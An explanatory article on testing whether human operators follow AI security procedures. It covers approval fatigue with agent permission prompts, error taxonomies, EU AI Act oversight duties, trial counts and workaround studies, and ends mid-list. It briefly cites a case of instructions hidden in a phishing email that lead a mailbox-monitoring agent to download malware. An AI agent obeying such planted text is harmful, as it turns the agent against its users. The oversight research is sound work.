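# Human-factors security testing: whether operators follow AI security procedures in practice

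## Written AI security procedures and what operators do with them

Human-factors security testing checks whether the people who run a system follow their organisation's written security rules. The operators of an AI system are the people who use, supervise or maintain it and have to follow a procedure for it, such as developers, clinicians, police officers or security analysts. An AI security procedure is a written rule on what an operator must or must not do to keep the system, its data and its actions within authorised limits. The field draws on the psychology of accidents, research into automated control rooms and cockpits, and studies of how office workers handle passwords.

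Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is an AI agent, meaning that it carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as running commands on a developer's machine. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before a sensitive action, and the developer approves or refuses. Anthropic's documentation makes the user "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". A developer might read the first few prompts closely, but nearly all of them are for harmless actions, such as listing a folder, running tests or installing a package. By the fiftieth, the developer might click "approve" as soon as the prompt appears, and would probably still claim to follow the rule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

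*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for a whole task. In a test with a planted dangerous command, the share of testers who stopped it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automated check as the default on several plans, so it had a reason to choose figures that make manual review look bad. The 97% approval rate is also weak evidence of careless review by itself, because a developer who reads every command should still approve 97 in 100 if 97 are sound. The contrast with plans is more suggestive, though a user may reject a plan only because they want the feature built another way. A developer who has studied the plan may also feel that its commands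 are already settled. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

### The kinds of procedure

Permission prompts are one of several kinds of AI security procedure. Some procedures put legal duties of human oversight into practice, and others counter known methods of attack. For example, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and partner agencies, describes how an attacker can hide instructions in a phishing email so that an agent monitoring the mailbox downloads malware. Most of the rules that operators encounter fall under seven headings.

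- Data entry: what information may go into which tool. A law firm might let its staff paste published judgments into a chatbot and forbid them to paste client files. For individuals who use agents, ASD (2026) advised in August that they keep to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.
- Permission prompts: which actions an agent may take only after a person has agreed. The joint guidance, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, asks for human approval where a mistake would be costly, with "system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records" as its examples. Network egress means sending data out of the organisation's network.
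- Review of outputs: what a person must check before using a result. A radiologist must look at a head scan herself before she signs a report that an AI tool has drafted.
- Credentials and access: which accounts and passwords an agent may hold. A developer gives the agent a read-only account and keeps the administrator password out of its reach. ASD (2026) recommended in July that organisations limit an agent's permissions to the minimum that its approved tasks need.
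- Isolation of test environments: before engineers test how well an agent can break into computers, one of them confirms that the test machine has no route to the internet or to live systems.
- Escalation of alerts: whom to tell, and how fast. An analyst who sees an agent contact an unknown server must ring the duty lead within fifteen minutes.
- Shutdown: who may stop the system, and on what signs. In one of the medical examples that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, work through, a clinical lead suspends an AI tool for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports the fault to the vendor.

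These rules vary widely in how much they leave to the operator's judgement. An engineer either tested the network connection or did not, but two conscientious people can read "sensitive" or "costly" differently, and many AI security procedures depend on such words.

### Work as written and work as done

Work as written is the task as the procedure describes it, and work as done is the task as people perform it. Under the written procedure, the developer reads and judges the command at every prompt before deciding. In practice, the developer reads closely for a while, then skims, and may then change a setting so that the prompts no longer appear. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts.

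Part of the gap comes from the procedure itself. Suppose a developer sees 200 prompts in a day and needs 30 seconds to judge each one properly. Following the rule then takes 100 minutes a day, which the project plan probably doesn't allow for. Gaube and colleagues describe the conditions that must hold before a person can oversee an AI system. The relevant information must reach the overseer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must also have the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention must be practicable at that moment. Written procedures usually assume that most of these conditions are met.

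Written procedures cannot cover every situation, so an operator who departs from one may be making up for something it left out. A tester who finds such a departure still has to find out whether it was a fault.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes, workarounds and sabotage

The usual scheme for this comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose *Understanding adverse events* (1995) separates errors, which are problems in handling information, from violations, which are problems of motivation. Errors include slips, lapses and mistakes. In a slip, the plan was sound but an action came out wrong, usually because the person's attention was elsewhere. In a lapse, the plan was also sound but the person's memory failed. In a mistake, the person did what they intended, but the plan was wrong. They may have applied a familiar rule where it did not fit or reasoned badly about a new situation.

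A violation is a deliberate departure from the rule. In most violations, the person intends the act but not the harm that may follow. A workaround is a violation committed to get legitimate work done. In a malicious violation, the operator wants the harm, or wants something they know will cause it. The table applies the scheme to a developer who supervises an agent.

| Departure | Did the act go as intended? | Did the operator know it broke the rule? | Did the operator accept harm as the aim or the price? | Example |
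|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | No | No | No | Means to click "refuse" and hits "approve" |
| Lapse | No | No | No | Means to revoke the agent's temporary password after the job, and forgets |
| Mistake | Yes | No | No | Reads a deletion command, believes that it touches only test files, and approves it |
| Workaround | Yes | Yes | No | Turns the prompts off to finish a release on time |
| Malicious violation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approves a command that copies customer records, in order to sell them |

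The same act can belong to different categories, depending on what the operator knew and intended. For example, an analyst working to a deadline might paste client data into a chatbot that is shadow AI, meaning a tool that people use for work without the organisation's approval. If she meant to paste it into the approved tool in the next browser tab, it was a slip. If she always removes the client names first but forgot this time, it was a lapse. If she believed the chatbot was approved because her firm has a licence for another product from the same vendor, it was a mistake. If she knew the rule but wanted to finish the report on time, it was a workaround, and if she wanted a copy of the data to take to her next employer, it was malicious. A network log would show the same transfer to the same outside address in all these cases.

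*The Impact of Coworkers’ Safety Violations on an Individual Worker*, a study of construction crews, separates routine violations, in which people cut corners to save time or effort, from situational ones, in which something missing from the workplace makes the rule hard to keep. If the analyst admits she knew the rule, her violation could still be either kind. It was routine if the firm's approved tool could have handled the file a little more slowly, and situational if no approved tool could open it. The deadline complicates this, since a manager who sets an impossible one has arguably created the obstacle. She may also have known the general rule but misjudged whether this spreadsheet counted as client data, which would make the act part mistake and part workaround.

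Sorting the failures is worthwhile because, as Reason insists, they have different remedies. A clearer window border might prevent the slip, a reminder might prevent the lapse, and training could correct the mistake. None of these would help an analyst who understood the rule but could not do her job without breaking it. She needs an approved tool that works, or a later deadline.

### Complacency, bias and override errors

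The developer at the fiftieth prompt fits Reason's scheme poorly. The click was intentional, so it was not a slip, and the developer may never have decided to break the rule. "Automation complacency", a term from research on automation, fits better. It means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. By that standard, glancing at one in twenty harmless commands may be enough, but glancing at nineteen in twenty deletions of live data may not be.

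Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. It overlaps with complacency, and researchers do not always separate the two. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, ties them to different failures of an aid that has worked well for a long time. Operators show automation bias when they follow the aid's wrong advice, and complacency when they fail to notice that it has missed something. For example, an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans might mark a harmless shadow. A radiologist who then reports a bleed without examining the region shows automation bias. If the tool fails to mark a real bleed on the next scan, and she misses it because she has stopped looking at unmarked scans, she shows complacency.

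Both terms describe how a person reaches a decision, whereas an override error depends on whether the decision was correct. An operator makes an override error by overruling an AI system or its safeguard when it was right, or by failing to overrule it when it was wrong. A complacent operator therefore makes no override error as long as the system or safeguard happens to be right. An operator who checks carefully can still make one by missing a subtle fault.

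Complacency and bias both tend to make operators accept too much. Operators who overrule a correct system usually do so for other reasons, such as distrust after a run of false alarms or impatience with a safeguard that blocks their work. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, an automated check blocks the agent from sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Anthropic explains that a user who wants the transfer anyway has to leave the mode or run the command by hand. If the check was right, that user has made an override error by acting, whereas the developer at the fiftieth prompt would make one by failing to act. A high refusal rate doesn't prove good oversight, because an operator who refused every prompt would block every useful command along with the dangerous ones.

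### Two roots of the field

The older of the two founding papers, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), considers process plants in which a computer does the controlling and a person stands by for emergencies. Bainbridge argued that designers who distrust human operators automate whatever they can, leaving people with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. One of these tasks is monitoring the machine. She cited laboratory work on vigilance that found even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The common remedy was to make the operator keep a log, but she objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

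That objection also applies, with little change, to permission prompts, which, like logs, make the operator do something at regular intervals in the hope that they will pay attention. Bainbridge was equally doubtful about written procedures. Because procedures cannot cover every possibility, the organisation expects operators to fill the gaps, and she thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Her paper is a short argument based on other people's findings rather than an experiment, and plant operators had long periods with little to do, whereas developers get frequent requests. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless apply her argument to AI agents, and add that long use of such systems weakens the skills needed for oversight. Theirs is a position paper, and they describe the evidence for agents as still emerging.

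This kind of testing also has origins in computer security research. In "Users Are Not the Enemy" (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse asked why employees broke password rules. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down in some form. Adams and Sasse found that the rules had often caused such behaviour, which security departments blamed on carelessness. People who had to change several passwords every month could not remember them, so they kept notes or chose a name and added a number. Users at the technology company thought that having to use individual passwords was incompatible with their work, which they did in groups. Most users were willing to take care when they could see a reason for it. The sample was small and the behaviour self-reported,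 but the study shifted attention from employees' failings to problems with the procedures themselves. Researchers can likewise ask whether a problem with a chatbot rule leads employees to break it.

### Why the policy and the managers are poor evidence

Checking that an organisation's AI policy names a reviewer for every risky action, and asking managers whether the reviews take place, would cost much less than testing operators but would not establish whether they follow the policy. Reading the policy can still reveal flaws in the procedure itself. When Gaube and colleagues wrote out the oversight arrangements for an AI hiring system, they saw that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. But a reader can't learn from the written arrangements whether either overseer opens the files. Gaube and colleagues accordingly judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood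 and severity of harm, which a policy document doesn't record.

Managers often know only a little more about what operators do than they could learn from the written procedure. In Adams and Sasse's study, the technology company's security staff were appalled to learn that an employee thought his wife's maiden name was a safe password, and they found out only because researchers had asked him. Operators have little reason to volunteer such information to the people who enforce the rules. The records that managers receive can also mislead them. One user in the same study carried out certain transactions under colleagues' passwords so that any trouble would be traced to those colleagues, and the transactions would have been recorded under a colleague's name in the audit trail. A folder of approved permission prompts has a similar weakness because it shows only that somebody clicked to approve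 them.

A manager's visit doesn't settle whether operators follow the procedures either, because they may act differently when the manager is absent. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose operators would go back to running the process by hand at night unless a manager was there.

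## Turning a written procedure into a test

Before testing whether operators follow a rule, testers have to decide what counts as following it. Some rules make this easy. Suppose a rule requires an analyst who sees an AI agent contact an unknown server to call the duty lead within fifteen minutes. To test it, someone has to settle five things.

- Trigger: the event after which the rule applies. Here, an alert about an unknown server appears on the analyst's screen.
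- Required act: what the operator must then do, which is to ring the duty lead.
- Time limit: fifteen minutes from the alert.
- Evidence: whatever the act leaves behind for someone else to check, such as an entry in the phone system.
- Opportunities: every occasion on which the trigger occurred, whether or not the analyst rang. The alert system's records supply the list.

Even this rule needs a small change, because it applies when the analyst "sees" the contact, and an analyst who never looked at the screen would never break it. If it applied when the alert appeared, a missed alert would count as a failure, and the tester could confirm the miss without asking the analyst what she noticed.

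Gaube and colleagues propose a template for documenting human oversight that covers several of the same things: the signals that reach the overseer, how often the overseer monitors them, the decision rule, and a record of the reasons. An organisation that has filled it in has much of the material for a test, but still needs a list of opportunities and a definition of failure.

### Working one rule through

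A company might give its developers a shorter rule: "Review agent commands before approving them." Every developer would understand roughly what it meant, but a tester could rarely show that someone had broken it. The table divides the rule into parts and gives one possible fix for each.

| Part | Words in the rule | What they leave open | A version that a tester can score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "agent commands" | Does listing a folder count? Is a script with forty steps one command or forty? | Any command or script that deletes data, sends data outside the company network or uses a live password |
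| Required act | "review" | Must the developer glance at the command, read it, or understand it? | The developer opens the full text, types which systems it will change, and refuses it if any of them lies outside the assigned task |
| Time limit | "before approving" | Can one approval cover later commands of the same kind? | After the final version of the command appears and before it runs, separately for each command |
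| Evidence | None | Could anyone tell afterwards? | A record of the command, the typed line, the decision and the time of each |
| Opportunities | None | Do commands count if they ran without a prompt? | Every command that meets the trigger, including those that ran while prompts were off |

"Review" is the hardest word to turn into a test because reviewing happens mostly in the developer's head. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that show how loosely such a word can be interpreted. Four groups of three people, with backgrounds in psychology or computer science, had to check whether an AI system had graded student tests correctly. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. They often tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred other approaches, such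 as concentrating on borderline grades, or on tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Afterwards, they wanted a clearer understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks. The workshops don't measure compliance, because participants were invited to think about different approaches to help design a better interface. But anyone scoring them on "check the grading" would have had to either pass them all or invent a stricter rule afterwards.

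The repaired version replaces the hidden act with one that leaves a record. Like the logs that Bainbridge distrusted, this record can be produced without any real checking. A developer might type "project folder" 200 times a day and never read a command. The tester therefore has to distinguish whether the developer performed the act (behavioural oversight), whether the act stopped what it should have stopped (effective oversight), and whether the developer believes they checked (perceived oversight). The typed line is evidence only of the first. To learn more, the tester needs to include commands for which the right decision is known in advance, so that wrong approvals can be identified.

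Some cases will still fall between pass and fail. A developer might immediately refuse a dangerous command without typing anything, which is safe but skips part of the procedure. Another might type the right systems and then approve a command that changes a system outside the task. The tester should decide how to score such cases before seeing any results, because afterwards it will be tempting to score them in the company's favor.

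An easy way to find wording that is still vague is to have two people score the same twenty recordings separately and compare their scores. Each disagreement identifies a phrase that needs work. Agreement alone is weak evidence of clear wording when nearly everyone passes. Two scorers who each passed 90% of the recordings at random would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the scorers should look most closely at the recordings that at least one of them failed.

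Developers who received only the short rule never agreed to type anything, so it would also be unfair to fail them for leaving it out. Under the original wording, the tester can count only the plainest violations, such as approving a forty-line script half a second after it appeared. Any other failures are findings about the rule, and the company should issue the repaired version before holding anyone to it.

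### Counting the opportunities

Once the test has a definition of a correct act, compliance is a fraction:

compliance = correct acts ÷ opportunities

To measure compliance, a security team needs to count how often a rule applied as well as how often developers broke it. Suppose the team finds ten commands that developers approved without review last month. Compliance was 75% if the rule required review of 40 commands, and 99.75% if it required review of 4,000. A rise from ten violations to twenty might also mean only that the developers gave their agents twice as much work.

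The list of opportunities to comply has to come from a source that doesn't depend on whether the operator complied. Permission prompts fail this test, although the software already records them, because a developer who turns them off disappears from the count. Suppose there are 100 sessions, each with 40 commands that fall under the rule, and prompts are off in 25 sessions, matching the 25% share that Anthropic reported for interactive Claude Code sessions. If the developers properly review 2,700 of the 3,000 commands for which they see a prompt, compliance appears to be 90%. But the rule covered all 4,000 commands, so the true figure is 67.5%.

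Easy opportunities can also hide failures on hard ones. If 980 of 1,000 commands are harmless, a developer who approves everything unread is right 98% of the time but lets through all 20 dangerous commands. To avoid this, testers report the catch rate for harmful items alongside the false-block rate for harmless ones.

The tester must also choose whether to measure compliance by command or by person. Suppose one developer handles 900 commands and reviews 95% of them, while ten colleagues handle ten each and review half. Compliance is 90.5% over all 1,000 commands, but the average across the eleven developers is about 54%. The 90.5% figure better reflects how many commands ran unreviewed, which is what matters for damage this month. If the company plans to give everyone the same workload next month, the average across developers is probably the better forecast.

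### Duties in the EU AI Act

Many organisations will have to base some of their procedures on legislation, which is not written with testing in mind. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

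Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as at 27 July 2026). They must also be able "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output, termed automation bias in the Act.

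The duty to make a halt possible is easy to test. A tester can ask an overseer to stop the system from her own account during an ordinary shift, and record whether it reaches a safe state and how long that takes. Awareness of automation bias is much harder to test, because an overseer may be able to define the term, believe that it applies to her, and still accept the next wrong output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives an example of an item that an auditor's checklist might include, which states that the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs". An attendance sheet from a training course would be enough to satisfy this item.

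For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, Article 14 of the EU AI Act can be tested almost as written. The deployer may act or make a decision on an identification only if at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The trigger is a decision to act on an identification, and the required act is two prior confirmations. If a system produces 400 matches and the deployer acts on 50, there are 50 opportunities to comply. If 45 of those have two prior confirmations on file, compliance is at most 90%.

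It may be lower, depending on how the tester defines "separately". A colleague who can see the first person's verdict before giving his own may simply repeat it. One person who knows a colleague's password can even make both entries. A stricter test would hide the first verdict until the second person had entered his. The two-person requirement also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so the tester has to establish which identifications it covers before counting any.

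Article 14 mostly concerns how providers design and supply systems, and Article 26 sets out what deployers must do with them. The table uses the wording in the European Commission's *Article 26* as it stood in May 2026.

| Duty of the deployer | What a tester could count | Where the wording leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Share of shifts with a named, trained overseer who had the right to stop the system | How much competence and support is "necessary" |
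| Suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority if there is reason to think its use presents a risk | Hours from the first report of a problem to suspension and to each notice | When a suspicion becomes a reason, and what delay is "undue" |
| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | Share of sampled days in the past six months for which the logs exist | Which logs are under the deployer's control |
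| Tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work | Share of affected workers who had notice before first use | Who counts as affected |
| Request authorisation for certain later biometric searches for criminal suspects within 48 hours at most | Share of such searches with a request in time | Which first identifications fall outside the duty |

These duties fall on the deployer as an organisation, but a person has to carry them out. A hospital therefore needs a procedure that names who decides to suspend a diagnostic tool and which signs they should act on. A tester can then check whether staff follow it. The hospital can also define "without undue delay" as a fixed period, say four hours, and the tester can check whether staff act within it. This would measure compliance with the hospital's own rule, and a court might still interpret the Act differently.

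The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. This postponed Articles 14 and 26, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

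Deployers already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. But under the Omnibus, a deployer need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual, so a company could meet the duty by running suitable courses, whatever its operators did afterwards.

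Neither article requires deployers to measure how their operators behave, though Article 26 requires them to monitor how the AI system operates. Harmonised technical standards, which give a presumption of conformity with the Act, do not yet fill this gap. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) described them as still to come and as setting out how providers can comply. The Omnibus requires the Commission's guidelines to cover Article 26, so official advice to deployers on measurement may yet appear. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and begins with the design of the system.

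Langer and colleagues expect compliance testing to end up somewhere between checklists and experiments. In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected its errors, intervened when necessary and overrode the decisions that should be overridden. Experiments are expensive and need people trained to run them. Their results may not apply to another workplace, and nobody has established how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. But Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications the organisation thought of afterwards.

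They suggest running an experiment only if the checklist does not give a clear enough result. But a checklist can give a very clear result that is wrong. A company with a full set of training certificates and a working stop button would pass every item, even if its overseers approved everything. It would be safer to use the checklist first to find obvious gaps, and then choose which procedures get an experiment based on the possible harm. How oversight of agents works in practice is also an open research question. In an international statement of AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for post-deployment studies of when and how oversight shifts and where risk management holds up under real use.

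### How many trials are enough

A company that tests its operators directly has to choose how many trials to run. Suppose each trial puts an operator in a situation with a known right response. Ten trials without a failure are weak evidence that operators follow the procedure, because operators who fail 5% of the time would still pass all ten about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.05, this chance first drops below 5% at 59 trials, where it is about 4.8%. A tester who sees no failures in 59 independent trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. This means that if the true rate were 5% or more, 59 trials without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty.

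| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Independent trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. The number of trials needed grows quickly as the limit gets lower, which is a problem because the failures that matter most are often rare. A limit of 5% may also be less reassuring than it sounds. If operators face 2,000 dangerous commands a year, a failure rate just under 5% would let nearly 100 through.

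With one failure, the tester needs 93 trials instead of 59 to support the same claim. The tester has to fix the number of trials and the number of failures allowed beforehand, because a company that keeps repeating the test until it gets a run with no failures will probably get one eventually. If the true failure rate is 5%, each batch of 59 trials has about a 5% chance of having no failures, and ten batches have about a 39% chance of including at least one clean batch.

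All of this assumes independent trials, and trials with the same person are not independent. A careful developer will tend to pass all ten of hers, and a developer who never reads commands will tend to fail all ten of his. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of trials per operator and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results from the same operator. If ρ is 0, an operator's result on one trial doesn't help predict their result on the next. If ρ is 1, each operator either always passes or always fails. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials.

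With 20 operators, 10 trials each and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 200 trials are equivalent to about 71 independent ones. If nobody fails, the tester can rule out a failure rate above about 4.1%. Treating all 200 trials as independent would give a limit of 1.5%, which is far lower than the test supports. The next table keeps ρ at 0.2 and varies how the tester divides the trials among operators.

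| Operators | Trials each | Total trials | Worth in independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 71 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 111 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Going from 10 trials per operator to 50 takes five times the work but adds only 22 independent trials. With 20 operators and this value of ρ, more trials per operator could never raise the number of independent trials above 100. Doubling the number of operators and halving the trials for each adds more independent trials without increasing the total number run. A company with only 20 operators can't do this and may have to accept a weaker claim.

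The tester rarely knows ρ, and a test that everyone passes can't be used to estimate it. An earlier test with some failures can supply a value. Otherwise, it makes sense to try several values. With ρ = 0.05, the 200 trials are worth about 138 independent trials, but with ρ = 0.5 they are worth only 36, which is too few to rule out a failure rate of 5%. The design effect is only approximate here, because it describes how much an estimated average varies, not the chance of a test with no failures.

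The extreme case, where ρ is 1, can be calculated exactly. Suppose one operator in twenty never reads commands and the rest always do, so the failure rate is 5%. A random sample of 20 people from a large workforce has about a 36% chance of including only operators who always read commands, in which case the test would find no failures however many trials each person did.

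## Finding workarounds by watching and interviewing operators

A test with a fixed definition of failure counts only the departures from procedure that its designers thought of. For example, a company may require developers to type a list of the systems a command will change, and check only that the list is there. It may never notice that one developer has written a script to fill it in. Researchers find workarounds like this by watching operators or asking them about their work, ideally before anyone designs the test.

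### Four methods, from the closest to the most distant

In shadowing, a researcher follows an operator through a shift. She lists the procedure's steps beforehand, then notes which ones the operator does, skips, reorders or adds, and what else is going on, such as a phone call or a flat battery. Shadowing captures habits that operators no longer notice and so wouldn't mention in an interview. It reveals little about motives, and it can miss rare workarounds. If a workaround occurs in one task in fifty, a researcher who watches 60 independent tasks has about a 30% chance of never seeing it (0.98^60 ≈ 0.30). Shadowing also misses workarounds that happen elsewhere, such as an operator using a chatbot at home.

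Most people follow rules more closely when someone is watching, so shadowing probably undercounts workarounds. One response is to hide what the observer is looking for. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, a study of four Dutch hospitals, used disguised observation, which usually means that staff know someone is watching but not exactly why. Disguised observation needs careful ethical review, and staff who later learn the real purpose may not cooperate again. It may be simpler to stay until people get used to the observer, and then compare records from watched and unwatched days. If a developer spends 12 seconds on each deletion command when watched and 2 seconds when unwatched, the difference is a rough measure of the observer's influence.

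A contextual interview also takes place at the operator's desk, but the researcher asks questions as the work goes on. She might ask why a developer refused one command and approved the next, or to see the settings he uses. His answers can reveal reasons and obstacles, which matter because behaviour alone often doesn't show whether something is a workaround. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, had to rely on reported causes to identify some workarounds. It counted not checking a patient's identity band as a workaround where the obstacle was the time the check took. But the questions interrupt the work and change it. A developer who has just explained how he checks commands will probably check the next one more carefully.

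Researchers can also ask for an account of one particular incident, such as the last time the operator approved something without reading it. They go through what the operator was trying to do, what was on the screen, what the operator did and what happened next. Operators asked "Do you review commands?" tend to give the official answer, which is harder to do when the question is about last Tuesday. This method can cover events that are rare or happen in private. Nobody was observing at the time, so the research didn't affect the behaviour, but it can affect the account. Operators choose what to admit, and they tend to remember dramatic events and explain them too neatly afterwards. Researchers also can't calculate a rate from the incidents they collect, because operators don't report the uneventful occasions.

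Anonymous surveys give researchers the least direct view of the work, but let them reach hundreds of people and estimate how common a known workaround is. Surveys rarely uncover new workarounds, and researchers usually can't check the answers. Respondents may feel watched even without an observer, and a promise of anonymity isn't very convincing when their employer sends the link and the form asks them to name their four-person team.

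### The hospital barcode study

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, showed how much researchers can learn by combining methods. They studied systems in which a nurse scans the barcodes on a patient's wristband and the medicine, and a computer checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are right. Between 2003 and 2006, they drew on five sources of data from an academic hospital in the Midwest and a group of four hospitals on the East Coast.

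- Observation: 62 structured observations and the shadowing of 31 nurses at two hospitals, on day and evening shifts.
- Interviews: 29 nurses, as well as pharmacists, nursing leaders and IT directors, some of them from one further hospital.
- Meetings: two of the researchers sat in on staff meetings where people discussed problems with the system.
- Failure analysis: a team that included nurses, pharmacists, doctors and engineers listed 202 ways in which giving medicines could go wrong, of which 92 involved the barcode system.
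- Override logs: one month of records from the four East Coast hospitals, covering 307,698 administrations of medicine, with the reasons that nurses gave for each override.

The researchers used each source to guide their use of the others. Observers noted the sequence of actions that led to a workaround, and nurses' remarks sometimes pointed to the cause. The reasons in the logs helped the researchers decide what to look for in further observations and interviews. They then agreed on a definition of each apparent workaround, checked the hospitals' policies to confirm that it broke a rule, and reviewed the evidence again. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause.

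No single source would have produced that list. Seven of the 15 types involve leaving out a step, such as giving a medicine without scanning the patient. The failure analysis identified all seven, observation identified five, and the interviews and the logs identified two each. Only observation revealed that nurses took the scanner into a patient's room and left the cart in the corridor, where they couldn't see the cart's warning that the medicine was for somebody else. Some carts were too big for the rooms or had to stay plugged in.

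In another workaround, nurses copied patients' wristband barcodes and stuck the copies to carts, doorjambs or the scanner itself, or wore several around a sleeve. Scanning a copy produces the same record as scanning the one on the patient's wrist, so an auditor with only the log would see full compliance.

Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the medications they charted and for 4.2% of the patients. An override meant that the nurse recorded giving a medicine without a confirming scan. Sometimes the system had warned of a mismatch, but often the barcode was torn, the wristband was missing, or the pharmacy had sent two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only a 40 mg one. Many overrides were therefore probably reasonable, and the figures don't include the copied wristbands. This makes the 10.3% a better measure of how often the system didn't fit the work than of how often nurses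 broke the rules.

The nurses knew that the observers were studying how they gave medicines, so they may have hidden some habits. Koppel and colleagues identified the errors each workaround could cause but did not measure how many it caused. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* is the plan for a later study of that link at several hospitals.

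### Two explanations from security research

Many of the causes Koppel and colleagues found were faults in equipment or supplies, but people also abandon rules they could follow. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, proposed that employees weigh the drawbacks and benefits of complying with each security demand, and that organisations should manage compliance like a financial budget. People comply up to a threshold, beyond which they comply less.

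Suppose a developer is willing to spend about 40 minutes a day on security, and already spends 25 on permission prompts and 10 on classifying data. A new rule that takes 15 minutes brings the total to 50. If the company tests only the new rule, it may find excellent compliance and miss that the developer has started to skim the prompts. On this account, a tester should list everything that security staff ask of the same operator, including rules unrelated to AI. How burdensome a demand feels to the operator matters more than the minutes it takes, which are only a rough substitute.

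Interview evidence supports part of this. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, analysed 126 employees' reasons for breaking security policies and pointed to a perceived conflict between security and productive work. But that doesn't show that separate demands draw on one shared budget. Nobody knows the size of an operator's budget in advance, so anyone can easily explain a failure afterwards by saying the budget had run out. A fairer test would remove an unrelated burden, such as monthly password changes, for half the developers and see whether they review commands more carefully than the rest.

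*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) offers a different explanation. It describes employees who care about security but believe they can't follow the official policy, so they devise an alternative that the security department doesn't know about. For example, a team that has waited weeks for individual accounts on an approved AI tool might share one account, but change its password every Friday and keep client names out of it. This team has replaced a precaution rather than simply dropping it, as an operator whose compliance budget has run out would. A pass-or-fail score would treat both as failures, but an interviewer can tell them apart by asking what the operator does instead of following the procedure.

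The precautions operators devise themselves may be poor, because operators know only part of the risk. For example, the details of a deal might identify the team's client even without a name. But these precautions show which parts of the rule people think are worth the effort, and they give the security department a starting point for a rule that people can follow.

### How developers oversee agents

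Developers make similar compromises when they supervise AI agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The interviewer asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work, without defining oversight for them. The answers fell into four categories.

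- A priori control: setting limits before the task, for example by listing what the agent must never delete.
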